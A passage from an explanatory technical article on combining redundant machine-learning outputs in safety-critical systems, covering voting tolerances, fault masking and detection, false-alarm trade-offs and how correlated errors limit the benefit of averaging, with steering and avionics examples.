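# Averaging redundant machine-learning outputs, and when averaging hides a fault

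## Why several models estimate the same quantity, and how their outputs become one

In engineering, redundancy means giving a task to more components than it needs, so that the system can detect or survive the failure of one. Designers have long doubled or tripled the sensors and computers in safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill people. Some now do the same with machine learning. Two or more trained models estimate the same quantity, such as a steering angle, the distance to an obstacle, or the position of a box around a pedestrian in a camera image. The system compares their outputs and acts on the arithmetic mean of those that agree. Each redundant source is called a *channel*, and usually consists of one trained model, its input and the hardware that runs it. *Consolidation* turns the channels' outputs into the one value that the rest of the system uses.

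A single model gives little warning when it is wrong. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) points out that most neural-network classifiers have no "don't know" output. A network that cannot recognise an image therefore still names a class for it. A second model provides another estimate to compare with the first.

### What two channels can do, and what a third adds

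When two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the two numbers alone do not show which. If a third channel agrees with one of them, the other is more likely to be wrong. Navigators with two chronometers that showed different times had the same problem, and a third chronometer let them average the two closest readings.

The number of channels depends on what the system has to do after a fault. A factory machine can often stop, but a car at motorway speed still needs a steering angle. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from engineers in the aircraft, rail and car industries, describes the two usual designs. A system with two channels can detect an error and switch to a safe state. A system with three can keep operating, and it may also exclude the faulty channel or bring it back to a correct state.

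Suppose that each channel is wrong on a share p = 0.01 of inputs, that the channels err independently, and that outputs are either right or wrong. A two-channel system that withholds its output at every disagreement gives a wrong answer only if both channels err, which happens on at most p², or 1 in 10,000 inputs, but it gives no output on about 2% of inputs. A three-channel system that follows any two agreeing channels fails when two or three of them err together, with probability F = 3(1 − p)p² + p³, or about 3 in 10,000. It hardly ever has to withhold its output, which is the main benefit of the third channel. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, take the formula for F from older work on computer hardware and also report cases in which a two-model system was more reliable than a three-model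 one. They consider independent errors an unlikely assumption, so the figures above are probably optimistic.

Their own design for vehicle perception switches between the two modes. While three models are running, the system needs two similar outputs. If one model drops out, the remaining two must match, or the system skips the decision. If only one is left, the system accepts its output. Safety-critical systems usually limit consecutive skips because a controller cannot wait indefinitely.

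### From N-version programming to N-version machine learning

Three identical computers protect well against a broken chip, assuming that hardware components fail independently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, states this assumption explicitly. A design mistake is in every copy, so protecting against one requires channels that perform the same function through separate designs.

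N-version programming applied this idea to software. Chen and Avizienis proposed that N independent teams each write a program to the same specification, and that the system run every program on each input and combine the results by majority vote or some other consensus. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the scheme as a software counterpart of hardware redundancy whose ideal benefit depends entirely on the versions failing independently. The scheme also needs a supervising program, which, according to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016), gives all versions consistent inputs, synchronises them, enforces deadlines and runs the decision algorithm. Redundant models need the same supervision. For example, three healthy networks given camera frames from different moments can disagree because the road has curved in between.

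N-version machine learning replaces the separately written programs of N-version programming with separately trained models. Wen and colleagues distinguish it from ensemble learning, which combines several learners to build one better model. An N-version system treats finished models as black boxes and works on their outputs during operation. The two approaches share some aims and mathematics, but ensemble builders mostly care about accuracy, while N-version builders also want to know when a model has failed.

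Identical copies of one model add little because, as *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) warns, they could all fail in the same way. Designers can vary the architecture, the training data, the random starting weights or the input. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* describes a car with two cameras and two classifiers for traffic signals, which can run two models on one image, one model on two images, or two models on two images. Which arrangement is most reliable depends on how the errors overlap. In the laboratory's small test on 980 handwritten zeros, there were only two images that a random forest, a support vector classifier and a convolutional network all misclassified. But handwritten zeros are easy to classify, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which different models' errors were highly correlated.

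### The procedure, in order

First, the channels produce their values for the same moment. The system then checks the difference between each pair of outputs against a *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The channels whose outputs agree form the *consistent set*. The system takes the mean of their outputs, then raises an alarm or writes a record that names any channel left out.

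Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues (2018), in *Model Fusion*, built a similar system for steering. They took three independently designed networks, Chauffeur, Autumn and Rambo, from an open competition for self-driving software run by the training company Udacity, and altered recorded road images to imitate rain, fog, snow and changes of light. Their voter compares the three steering angles in pairs, using thresholds based on each network's largest deviation from the recorded angle on earlier data. If two angles agree and the third differs from both, the voter drops the third and averages the other two, giving more weight to the network with the better record. If no pair agrees, it reports a double error.

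The separate designs helped in this test, because Chauffeur did badly in snow and Rambo in fog. Averaged over the disturbances, the combined output had a root-mean-square error 40% below the average of the individual networks. That comparison is lenient, since a weak network raises the average error, but the combination also beat Autumn, the most consistent of the three. The paper calls its results preliminary. The experiment measured predicted angles on recorded images, so it does not show how a car would have driven.

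Redundant outputs can be used both to estimate a value and to check whether every channel is healthy, but a consolidation rule that serves one purpose well can discard the information needed for the other. Doran and Reif's experiments on images of handwritten digits illustrate this. They combined two versions of a convolutional network that differed in numerical precision. When they required both to name the same digit, the pair was right on 99.33% of the test images, wrong on 0.21% and undecided on 0.46%. When they instead added the two networks' scores and took the highest total, the pair was right on 99.63%. Addition always yields an answer, so the remaining 0.37% were all wrong. Adding the scores gave more correct digits but removed the undecided outcome, which had been the only sign that the networks disagreed. A system can have both benefits if it also compares the networks' answers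 separately and keeps the result. One disagreement is still weak evidence of a fault, since healthy networks also differ on hard images.

### Close but unequal numbers

Two calculators that add the same figures should give the same total, so a comparison can require an exact match. Networks with different designs or training data compute slightly different functions. Given the same road image, one may put the steering angle at 10.3 degrees and another at 9.9 without either being faulty. Two copies of one network can match exactly. Doran and Reif presented the same image to a network 10,000 times and got the same result every time. But comparing copies only tests whether the hardware computed correctly. Copies may also disagree in the field because, as Wen and colleagues observe, networks give somewhat random results outside a controlled environment with identical inputs. Requiring exact equality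 would raise an alarm at almost every step, so the comparison allows a tolerance, which the designer derives from the size of normal errors.

The mean makes sense when a value between two outputs is also a possible answer. Angles, distances, box coordinates and probabilities can be averaged this way, with some care. For example, compass headings of 359 and 1 degree have an arithmetic mean of 180, which points the opposite way. Averaging steering angles can also fail. If one network would pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, the mean leads straight into it. Comparing the two angles before averaging catches this case if they differ by more than the tolerance.

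Class labels can't be meaningfully averaged. If one model classifies a sign as a speed limit of 20 and another as 70, the mean is 45, which neither model output. A majority vote works on labels, but it gives no output when three models choose three different classes. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes an alternative called soft voting, which adds up the probabilities that the models assign to each class and picks the class with the highest total. Dividing the totals by the number of models would not change which class wins, so soft voting is equivalent to averaging the probabilities and picking the class with the highest average.

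Object detectors output both labels and box coordinates, so a system has to match the boxes before it can average them. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes a method that groups boxes with the same class label if the area they share is a large enough fraction of the total area they cover. The system can then keep every group, only those that at least half of the detectors found, or only those that all of them found. Another method, weighted boxes fusion, averages the coordinates of overlapping boxes and gives more weight to more confident detections.

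### Faults, masking and hiding

Avizienis and colleagues distinguish failures, errors and faults. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or presumed cause of an error. A flipped bit in a steering network's memory is a fault, the wrong angle that results is an error, and the car's departure from its lane is a failure. A fault is dormant while it causes no error. In statistics and machine learning, "error" usually means the distance between an estimate and the true value. The *normal error bound*, δ, uses this sense of the word and is the largest distance from the true value that a healthy channel is assumed to show.

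Many things can count as a fault in a learned channel:

- **Damaged hardware or weights.** Defective circuits can leave bits stuck at one value, and radiation can flip a bit that holds one of the network's learned parameters.
- **A corrupted input**, for example from a dirty lens or a failing camera.
- **An input unlike the training data.** Delseny and colleagues include operating conditions that do not match those of training, even though nothing in the channel has broken.
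- **A systematic training error**, such as wrong labels that teach the model to misjudge one kind of scene.
- **Tampering.** Wen and colleagues list adversarial inputs (small, deliberate alterations that mislead a network), poisoned training data and attacks through flaws in machine-learning software.

Different faults call for different kinds of variety among the channels. According to Delseny and colleagues, separate hardware is meant to protect against hardware failures, separate training sets against corrupted training data, and different kinds of model against weaknesses specific to one kind. They consider it an open challenge to estimate how well these differences prevent *common-mode errors*, in which several channels go wrong together and may agree on a wrong value.

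*Masking* a fault means keeping its effect out of the consolidated output, while *hiding* a fault means leaving it undetected. Masking is usually the purpose of redundancy, and Wen and colleagues count it as an advantage that masking can work without detecting or understanding the fault. A voter that drops a bad channel and raises an alarm masks the fault without hiding it, but one that drops the channel and keeps no record does both. The output is just as good in either case, but in the second nobody repairs the channel, and the *latent* fault leaves less protection against the next one. Avizienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", so practical designs generally combine it with error detection.

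### A steering example

Suppose three networks estimate the steering angle for a bend, and the correct angle is 10.0 degrees. The normal error bound is 1 degree. The tolerance is 2 degrees, because two healthy networks can each err by 1 degree in opposite directions. The two healthy networks give 10.3 and 9.9 degrees. The third is faulty, and the table shows what happens for two of its possible outputs.

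| Faulty output | Difference from 10.3 | Difference from 9.9 | Consistent set | Mean | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.0° | 4.7° | 5.1° | the two healthy networks | 10.10° | yes |
| 11.8° | 1.5° | 1.9° | all three networks | 10.67° | no |

When the faulty network outputs 15.0 degrees, the procedure works as intended. When it outputs 11.8 degrees, it is 1.8 degrees off, well beyond the normal error bound, but every pair of outputs is still within the tolerance. The mean moves from 10.1 to 10.67 degrees, and the car records all three channels as agreeing. The car doesn't know the correct angle, so it can't distinguish this fault from healthy operation. If the correct angle were 10.85 degrees, all three outputs would be within 1 degree of it, and the same three numbers would have come from healthy networks.

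## How the comparison decides that outputs agree

The true value is unknown while the system is running, so the comparison can only measure how far apart the outputs are, not each channel's error. The bound δ on normal error determines how much distance the comparison has to accept and how large a fault it can miss.

### Why the tolerance is twice the normal error

Let T be the true value, and let two healthy channels output x₁ and x₂, each within δ of T. The tolerance of 2 degrees in the steering example is one case of a general limit:

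|x₁ − x₂| ≤ |x₁ − T| + |T − x₂| ≤ δ + δ = 2δ

If δ is 1 degree and the correct angle is 10 degrees, healthy networks can output 9 and 11. With a tolerance of 1.5 degrees, the system would count these outputs as disagreeing and either drop a healthy network or raise a false alarm. A tolerance above 2 degrees would let larger faults through without preventing any more of these errors. If the networks differ in accuracy, each pair needs its own tolerance, equal to the sum of the two networks' error bounds. For example, a network accurate to within 0.5 degrees and one accurate to within 2 degrees can differ by 2.5 degrees.

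*A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection of a Control System* (AP, Babu and John, 2025) applies this rule to redundant measuring units in avionics, the electronics of aircraft and spacecraft. It calls a difference of more than 2δ a *miscomparison*. If δ is right, a miscomparison proves that at least one of the two channels is faulty. A common-mode error can also make the channels agree, so agreement does not prove that both are working.

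The rule assumes that both outputs describe the same moment. If the correct steering angle is changing by 20 degrees per second and one camera frame is 0.05 seconds older than the other, healthy networks can differ by a further degree, and the tolerance must increase to 3 degrees. *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) studied this problem in a simulation of a helicopter control system whose four computers ran on independent clocks. Several of the voting programs tested extrapolate the outputs to a common time before comparing them, so the tolerance does not have to allow for the delay.

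### A channel can be 3δ off and pass

Aysan, Punnekkat and Dobrin use the same two-to-one relation, with different symbols, in *VTV*, a voting scheme for real-time systems. A correct output lies within σ/2 of the true value, and two outputs may differ by up to σ. They also assume that incorrect outputs never contribute to a consensus. A proof by AP and colleagues shows that the tolerance alone does not guarantee this.

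Suppose that one channel outputs x + 3δ and all the others output x + δ. No two outputs differ by more than 2δ, so every pair agrees. With x = 10 and δ = 1, three steering networks would output 13, 11 and 11 degrees. Two different situations produce these numbers:

- The correct angle is 10 degrees. The two networks at 11 are just within the normal error bound, and the one at 13 is 3 degrees off.
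- The correct angle is 12 degrees. All three networks are exactly 1 degree off, and all three are healthy.

No rule that uses only these three numbers can distinguish the situations. If it rejects 13, it rejects a healthy network whenever the correct angle is 12. Adding channels doesn't remove the problem, because the proof still holds when any number of them output x + δ. All the healthy channels would then have to err by the full δ in the same direction. That would be rare among independent channels, but it is easier to imagine among networks that share training data.

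AP and colleagues therefore do not require perfect fault identification. Their voter marks each channel as miscomparing, not miscomparing, or maybe miscomparing. *Soundness* means that any channel it marks as miscomparing is more than δ from the truth, and any channel it marks as not miscomparing is at most 3δ from the truth. *Completeness* means that it marks every channel more than 3δ from the truth as miscomparing, and every channel within δ of the truth as not miscomparing.

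| Distance from the truth | Verdict that completeness requires |
|---|---|
| at most δ | not miscomparing |
| more than δ, at most 3δ | none |
| more than 3δ | miscomparing |

The faulty network that passed in the earlier example was 1.8 degrees off, so it falls in the middle band, where accepting it is sound.

### How many channels a verdict needs

Each measuring unit in this avionics design sends a reading and reports its own health as good or bad. Let f be the largest number of units that may be off by more than δ in the same cycle while still reporting good health. AP and colleagues show that 2f units are too few for completeness. For example, if f = 2 and four units read 10, 10, 16 and 16, the true value could be 10 or 16, and there is no way to tell which from the readings.

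When 2f + 1 units report good health, completeness becomes possible. Each such unit u can be compared with 2f others. If u differs by more than 2δ from at least f + 1 of them, at least one of those f + 1 is healthy. A unit more than 2δ from a healthy one must be more than δ from the truth, so u is faulty.

If u does not disagree with that many, it agrees with at least f others. Together with u, they make at least f + 1 units. At most f units are faulty, so at least one of these is healthy. If the healthy one is u, then u is within δ of the truth. If it is one of the others, u is within 2δ of a unit that is within δ of the truth, so u is within 3δ of the truth.

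A system needs three channels to identify one silent fault. A fault that a channel reports itself is easier to identify. If at most one of the three channels can fail at a time and one reports a fault, the other two must be healthy. Most neural networks have no comparable health report, so a designer who replaces sensors with networks has to treat every fault as silent.

The voter can still judge some units when there are fewer than 2f + 1. Suppose f = 2, δ = 1, and four units read 10.0, 10.4, 11.0 and 19.0. The unit reading 19.0 disagrees with the three others, at least one of which is healthy, so it is faulty. At most one of the remaining three is faulty, and each agrees with the other two, so the voter can clear them all. Such partial verdicts keep the voter from permanently excluding healthy units that it cannot fully judge.

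The voter selects one unit and passes on its reading instead of averaging. If the selected unit shows a fault, the voter repeats the previous reading for a limited number of cycles. AP and colleagues used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the design meets all 16 of its requirements. Their proofs take δ and f as given, concern conventional sensors, and do not cover the accuracy of a mean.

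### What to compare each output with

Checking every pair of outputs from n channels takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. A system could instead compare each output with one reference value, such as the median (the middle output when sorted by size) or the mean. The choice affects which faults the system detects.

Suppose that n − 1 healthy channels all output T and a faulty one outputs T + d. The faulty output pulls the mean towards itself, to T + d/n. Its own deviation from the mean is then

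d − d/n = d(n − 1)/n,

and each healthy channel deviates by d/n in the other direction. With three channels, the faulty one appears to be off by only two thirds of d, and each healthy one by a third of d.

When two channels differ by d, each deviates from their average by d/2, so the comparison shows that something is wrong but not which channel is faulty. In Davis's study, a four-channel system could lose two channels and continue, but once the last two drifted apart there was no longer any basis for trusting it. The Space Shuttle's computers averaged the last two inputs. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, identifying a faulty unit at that stage required built-in test equipment, which checks a unit without comparing it with others.

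Leaving a channel out of its own reference does not solve the problem, because it multiplies every deviation by the same factor, n/(n − 1). The faulty channel then deviates by the full d from the mean of the others, but each healthy channel deviates by d/(n − 1) because its reference includes the faulty one. If the tolerance is scaled by the same factor, the two tests give the same results.

The tolerance around the mean should be smaller than 2δ because, when all channels are healthy, none can deviate from their mean by more than 2δ(n − 1)/n, which is 1.33 degrees for three channels with δ = 1. The next table applies the references to the earlier steering outputs, in which 15.0 was the faulty output.

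| Reference | Tolerance | Deviation of 10.3° | Deviation of 9.9° | Deviation of 15.0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 10.3° | 2.00° | 0.00° | 0.40° | 4.70° |
| Mean of all three, 11.73° | 1.33° | 1.43° | 1.83° | 3.27° |
| Mean of the other two | 2.00° | 2.15° | 2.75° | 4.90° |

The median test rejects only the faulty network. Both tests against a mean reject all three, because the faulty output shifts the mean away from the healthy outputs. A system can avoid rejecting the healthy networks by removing the output with the largest deviation, recalculating the mean, and testing the rest again. After it removes 15.0, the other two outputs deviate from their mean by 0.2.

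If fewer than half of the channels are faulty, the median lies between the lowest and highest healthy outputs, and so within δ of the truth. A tolerance of 2δ around the median accepts every healthy channel and rejects every channel more than 3δ from the truth, which satisfies AP and colleagues' definitions with only n comparisons. This method is weak when the outputs split evenly. For example, outputs of 10, 10, 16 and 16 have a median of 13, and all four differ from it by 3. Comparing every pair would at least show that there are two groups.

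Davis's midvalue select voter calculates each channel's average difference from the other three and allows a difference of up to 4% of the signal's amplitude. If one channel is off by d, its average difference is d and each healthy channel's is d/3. A fault above 12% of the amplitude therefore puts all four channels outside the tolerance, unless the voter removes the worst one first. Her residual voter instead rejects a channel only if it differs from every other channel by more than the tolerance. A single bad channel therefore can't cause the healthy ones to be rejected, but if two channels have the same fault, they agree with each other and neither is rejected.

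### When A agrees with B and B with C, but not A with C

Unlike exact equality, agreement within a tolerance is not transitive, so A can agree with B and B with C even though A and C disagree. For example, if the tolerance is 2 degrees and A is 9.0, B is 10.5 and C is 12.0, then A and B differ by 1.5, as do B and C, but A and C differ by 3.0.

If δ really is 1 degree, a gap that large proves that A or C is faulty, but not which one. The system still has to choose a consistent set. If every pair in the set must agree, there are two equally large candidates, A with B (mean 9.75) and B with C (mean 11.25). Suppose the system picks the closer pair. When B is 10.4, it picks A and B, and the mean is 9.7. When B is 10.6, it picks B and C, and the mean is 11.3. A change of 0.2 degrees in the output of one healthy network therefore moves the steering angle by 1.6 degrees.

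AP and colleagues' rules accept all three channels when f = 1, since each agrees with at least one other. This is sound by their definitions, because no channel can be more than 3δ from the truth. A test against the median also accepts all three. The mean of the three then changes smoothly with B, but it includes a faulty channel, as the gap between A and C shows. A careful design would record that gap even when it cannot identify which channel is faulty.

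In *Application of majority voting and consensus voting algorithms in N-version software*, Tsarev, Durmuş and colleagues (2018) count two outputs as agreeing if a chain of agreements connects them, even when the two differ by more than the tolerance. They enter every pair of outputs in an agreement matrix, with 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and then change a 0 to a 1 wherever such a chain exists. In their example, five programs return 1.5531, 1.5533, 1.5544, 1.5546 and 1.5537, and the tolerance is 0.0005. The outputs 1.5531 and 1.5537 differ by 0.0006, but both agree with 1.5533, so the three form a majority and the voter accepts them.

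The repair puts each output in exactly one group, but it loosens the tolerance. In a chain of n outputs, the ends can be n − 1 tolerances apart. Five steering networks that output 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 degrees would all count as agreeing, although the extremes differ by 8. Kim, Vouk and McAllister (1998), in *Fault-tolerant software voters based on fuzzy equivalence relations*, observe that the problem gets worse as the number of versions grows. They treat agreement as a matter of degree while preserving transitivity, and report better results than classical voting in simulations when certain criteria hold.

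A voter that needs to return only one output can avoid part of the difficulty. *Voting with Dynamic Threshold Values for Real-Time Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei, 2005) gives an example with inputs of 6, 6.5 and 7 and a tolerance of 0.6. The inputs 6 and 7 disagree with each other, but both agree with 6.5, and the voter returns 6.5.

### False alarms and missed faults

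Choosing a tolerance is harder than a hard bound δ suggests, because large errors are usually rare but possible in practice. Any tolerance will therefore reject some healthy outputs. A wider tolerance rejects fewer of them but misses more faults. NASA calls the goals of few false alarms and few missed faults totally contradictory, and describes choosing thresholds for the Shuttle as extremely difficult.

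The Shuttle's engineers allowed each parameter to deviate from normal by 3s, where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely errors scatter. They allowed two parameters to differ by √2 × 3s, or about 4.2s. The factor is √2 because independent errors partly cancel. If they had treated 3s as a hard bound and doubled it, the allowed difference would have been 6s.

Suppose the errors of healthy steering networks are independent and normally distributed with s = 0.5 degrees. A faulty network has the same scatter plus a constant offset of 2.5 degrees. The system compares one pair of networks 20 times per second, or 72,000 times per hour.

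| Tolerance | Comparisons of two healthy networks that raise an alarm | False alarms per hour | Comparisons that miss the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0° | 15.7% | about 11,300 | 1.7% |
| 1.5° | 3.4% | about 2,440 | 7.9% |
| 2.12° (√2 × 3s) | 0.27% | about 194 | 30% |
| 3.0° (2 × 3s) | 0.002% | about 1.6 | 76% |

No tolerance in the table gives both few false alarms and few missed faults. With a tolerance that produces one or two false alarms an hour, the comparison misses this fault three times out of four. Davis's midvalue voter rejected a channel only after 20 consecutive bad readings, which makes a tight tolerance more practical. This helps less if errors persist from one reading to the next, as a network's probably do while the same confusing scene is in view.

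Using the table also requires knowing s. According to NASA, the engineers often had to derive it analytically because hardware tests had not produced enough data. For some equipment, the Shuttle could not have operated with an error as large as 3s, so the engineers tightened the tolerance and accepted more false alarms.

The same trade-off applies to late outputs. In *On Voting Strategies for Loosely Synchronized Dependable Real-Time Systems*, Aysan, Dobrin and colleagues multiply the permitted difference in arrival time by an adjustable coefficient, α. A value below 1 may reject outputs that are on time, while a value above 1 suits systems that can tolerate some genuine delays.

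Some faults go undetected at any useful tolerance. The Shuttle's rate gyros, which measure how fast the vehicle is turning, normally read close to zero in orbit. A gyro stuck at zero therefore agreed with the healthy ones, and NASA reports that the comparison could not detect this failure even with four gyros. If two failed this way unnoticed, the system could later exclude the two working gyros. A steering network stuck at 0 degrees would be equally hard to detect on a straight road.

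### Why δ is hard to justify for a learned model

The manufacturer of a sensor can often relate its noise to known physical causes and test the sensor across its operating range. A neural network's error depends on the whole image, and testing every image a car's camera might capture is impractical, so the network's designer can only measure errors on a sample and hope they are representative.

δ can be set to the largest error in the sample, much as the 2018 steering experiment did for its thresholds, but later errors can exceed it. If the next input comes from the same distribution as the sample, the chance that its error exceeds all m earlier ones is about 1/(m + 1). For 10,000 test images that is roughly 1 in 10,000, so the error of a network running at 20 frames per second would exceed δ about once every eight minutes on average. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so the large errors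 would come in bursts.

Setting δ to the largest error can also make the tolerance far too wide. Suppose that 99.9% of a network's errors are below 1 degree, but one badly labelled training image produces an error of 6. Setting δ to 6 gives a tolerance of 12 degrees, and the comparison may then be unable to identify a network that is 18 degrees off. Ignoring the worst 0.1% and setting δ to 1 degree makes the comparison useful again, but it will sometimes reject networks that are working normally, at a rate the designer has chosen deliberately. Errors on training images are a poor basis for either calculation, because the network was trained on those images and is usually less accurate on new ones.

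The estimates no longer apply when the inputs change. A network that stays within 1 degree on dry roads may err by 5 degrees in snow if its training data contained no snow. Two such networks can disagree because neither is accurate in snow, and slowing the car may then be sensible. But the usual response of excluding the channel judged faulty would remove a network that will work well again when the snow clears. Worse, both networks may make the same mistake in snow, and the comparison would then find that they agree.

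The reference data are also uncertain. The "true" steering angle in a recording is usually the one the human driver chose, and another competent driver might have steered a degree differently. Part of the measured error is therefore a difference in driving style, which widens the tolerance without improving safety.

### Fixed and dynamic tolerances

If normal errors vary with conditions, the tolerance can vary with them. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues object to a fixed tolerance in control systems because a difference of 1 is large between values near 2 and small between values near 120. Their dynamic tolerance is proportional to the values the voter expects in the current mode of operation.

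An invented flight controller illustrates the dynamic voter. During take-off and landing, when the values reach at most 5, the tolerance is a tenth of that maximum, or 0.5. It is 1.25 during ascent and descent and about 2.9 while cruising. On twelve sets of three inputs, a voter with a fixed tolerance of 0.6 returned a result five times, and the dynamic voter eight times. In one case, with inputs of 2.8, 3.4 and 4 and a correct value of 3, only the fixed voter returned a result, because 2.8 and 3.4 differ by more than the dynamic voter's tolerance of 0.5.

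Their main experiment simulated three redundant modules. The correct value followed a sine wave between 50 and 150. In each cycle, the program added a random error to each module, spread evenly between −e and +e, and sent the three values to the voter. The fixed tolerance was 0.5. The dynamic tolerance was 1% of the current value, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Over 10,000 cycles, they counted how often each voter's output was correct, incorrect, or missing because the inputs disagreed.

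With e = 1, the dynamic voter's reliability (the share of correct outputs) was about 27% higher, and its safety (the share of cycles without an incorrect output) was 23% better. In a second version with five modules, the dynamic voter again did better than the fixed one. Five modules gave fewer incorrect outputs than three, but also fewer correct ones.

These gains are weak evidence for dynamic tolerances as such. The experiment also used each voter's tolerance to judge whether that voter's output was correct. At a value of 100, an output that was off by 0.8 therefore counted as incorrect for the fixed voter but correct for the dynamic one. In the half of the cycles when the value was above 100, the dynamic tolerance was more than 1. No module could err by more than 1 when e = 1, so the dynamic voter could not be counted as wrong in those cycles. The simulated errors also did not grow with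 the value, and such growth is the reason to use a proportional tolerance. A fairer test would apply one standard of correctness to both voters and compare the dynamic tolerance, which averaged about 1.0, with a fixed tolerance of that size.

The idea is still reasonable for learned models, because their errors vary with conditions. A designer could measure δ separately for clear weather and heavy rain. If δ is 1 degree in clear weather and 3 degrees in rain, the tolerance would be 2 degrees in clear weather and 6 in rain. But a channel could then be 9 degrees off in rain and still pass, when errors are most dangerous. The system also has to recognise the conditions correctly. If it mistakes a dirty lens for rain, it will widen the tolerance that should have exposed the fault.

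### Positions, boxes and probabilities

Many models output something other than a single number. The limits 2δ and 3δ still apply if the measure of distance between outputs obeys the triangle inequality (a direct path is never longer than a detour), because the derivation used only that rule. For compass headings, the distance is the shorter way round the circle, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are 2 degrees apart.

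A system can compare two positions on the ground by testing each coordinate separately or by measuring the straight-line distance between them. If the tolerance is 2 metres on each coordinate, the system accepts two positions that are 2.8 metres apart diagonally. A vector that mixes metres and degrees has no natural single distance, so the designer needs separate tolerances or a scale that converts one unit into the other.

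The pairwise test is also weaker in two dimensions. If several numbers all lie within 2δ of each other, the midpoint between the lowest and the highest is within δ of all of them, so all the channels could be healthy. Three positions at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2δ also pass the pairwise test. But the point closest to all three, the centre, is about 1.15δ from each, so at least one channel must be faulty. The exact test is whether all the positions fit inside a circle of radius δ.

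Toman, Kovacs and colleagues (2012) use a circle to group the outputs of several algorithms that look for the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in medical images. Each algorithm proposes a position, each proposal has a weight, and the system chooses the circle that contains the greatest total weight. The circle's radius may not exceed that of the optic disc, which is known from clinical practice, so setting the tolerance requires no estimate of the algorithms' errors. Because the proposals are weighted, the system can choose well even when most of them are wrong.

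Bounding boxes are usually compared by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes are each 100 pixels square and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 8,000 of 12,000 pixels, which gives 0.67. Two 20-pixel boxes with the same shift do not overlap at all. A fixed threshold on this ratio therefore works like a dynamic tolerance that shrinks with the object. One minus the ratio obeys the triangle inequality, so if every healthy box scores at least 0.8 against the true box, any two healthy boxes score at least 0.6 against each other. When one detector finds a box and another finds none, there is no overlap to calculate, so the system has to count how many detectors found a box instead.

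Two models can give similar class probabilities but predict different labels. A common measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If one model gives a pedestrian 55% and a cyclist 45%, and another gives the reverse, the distance is 0.10, but the models choose different classes. If they instead give the pedestrian 99% and 60%, the distance is 0.39, but they choose the same class. A system that needs both the label and a usable degree of confidence should check both.

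The normal error bound is harder to define here, because a test image comes with a correct label but no correct probability. A designer can base the tolerance on how much healthy models usually differ, but then cannot deduce how far an accepted model may be from the truth. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of the difference between probability distributions, does not obey the triangle inequality, so neither the 2δ rule nor the 3δ limit applies to it.

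## What averaging improves, and why shared errors survive it

After comparing the outputs, the system takes the mean of those that agree. The mean is usually closer to the truth than a single output because some channels err upwards and others downwards, so part of the error cancels. An error that all channels make in the same direction doesn't cancel. It also leaves the outputs close together, so the comparison doesn't detect it.

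### How correlation limits the gain

Suppose that each of n channels outputs the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance σ² (the average squared error, which is the square of the standard deviation). The errors of any two channels have the correlation ρ, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when both channels always make the same error. The error of the mean then has the variance

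(1/n²)[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the brackets, nσ² is the sum of the channels' variances, and n(n − 1)ρσ² is the sum of their covariances, with each pair counted twice. The table gives the result for σ = 1.

| Correlation ρ | 3 channels | 5 channels | 10 channels | Unlimited channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

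If three steering networks each have an error standard deviation of 1 degree, the standard deviation of their mean is 0.58 degrees when their errors are independent, 0.82 when the correlation ρ between each pair is 0.5, and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9. Adding more networks cannot bring the variance of the mean below ρσ², where σ² is the variance of each network's error. At ρ = 0.5, averaging any number of networks gives a variance no lower than averaging two independent ones.

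When ρ is positive, each error can be split into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging divides only the private variance by n. In three networks trained on the same recordings, the private part might come from their random starting weights, and the shared part from a kind of bend that rarely appears in the recordings.

Averaging does not reduce a constant bias that all channels share. If every channel outputs the true value T plus a shared bias b plus its own error, the mean is T + b plus the average of those errors. For example, a crooked camera might make all three steering networks aim 1 degree too far left. If their other errors are independent with σ = 1 degree, one network has a mean squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the mean of three has 1 + 0.33 = 1.33. The mean of a thousand networks would still have a mean squared error of about 1.

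The formula also assumes equally accurate channels. If three independent networks have standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 degrees, their mean has a variance of (0.25 + 0.25 + 4)/9 = 0.5, twice that of either more accurate network alone.

### The part of the error that averaging removes

For a single input, the benefit of the mean can be calculated exactly. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of networks that estimate a continuous value. If m is the mean of the outputs xᵢ and T is the true value, then

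(m − T)² = (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − T)² − (1/n)Σ(xᵢ − m)²

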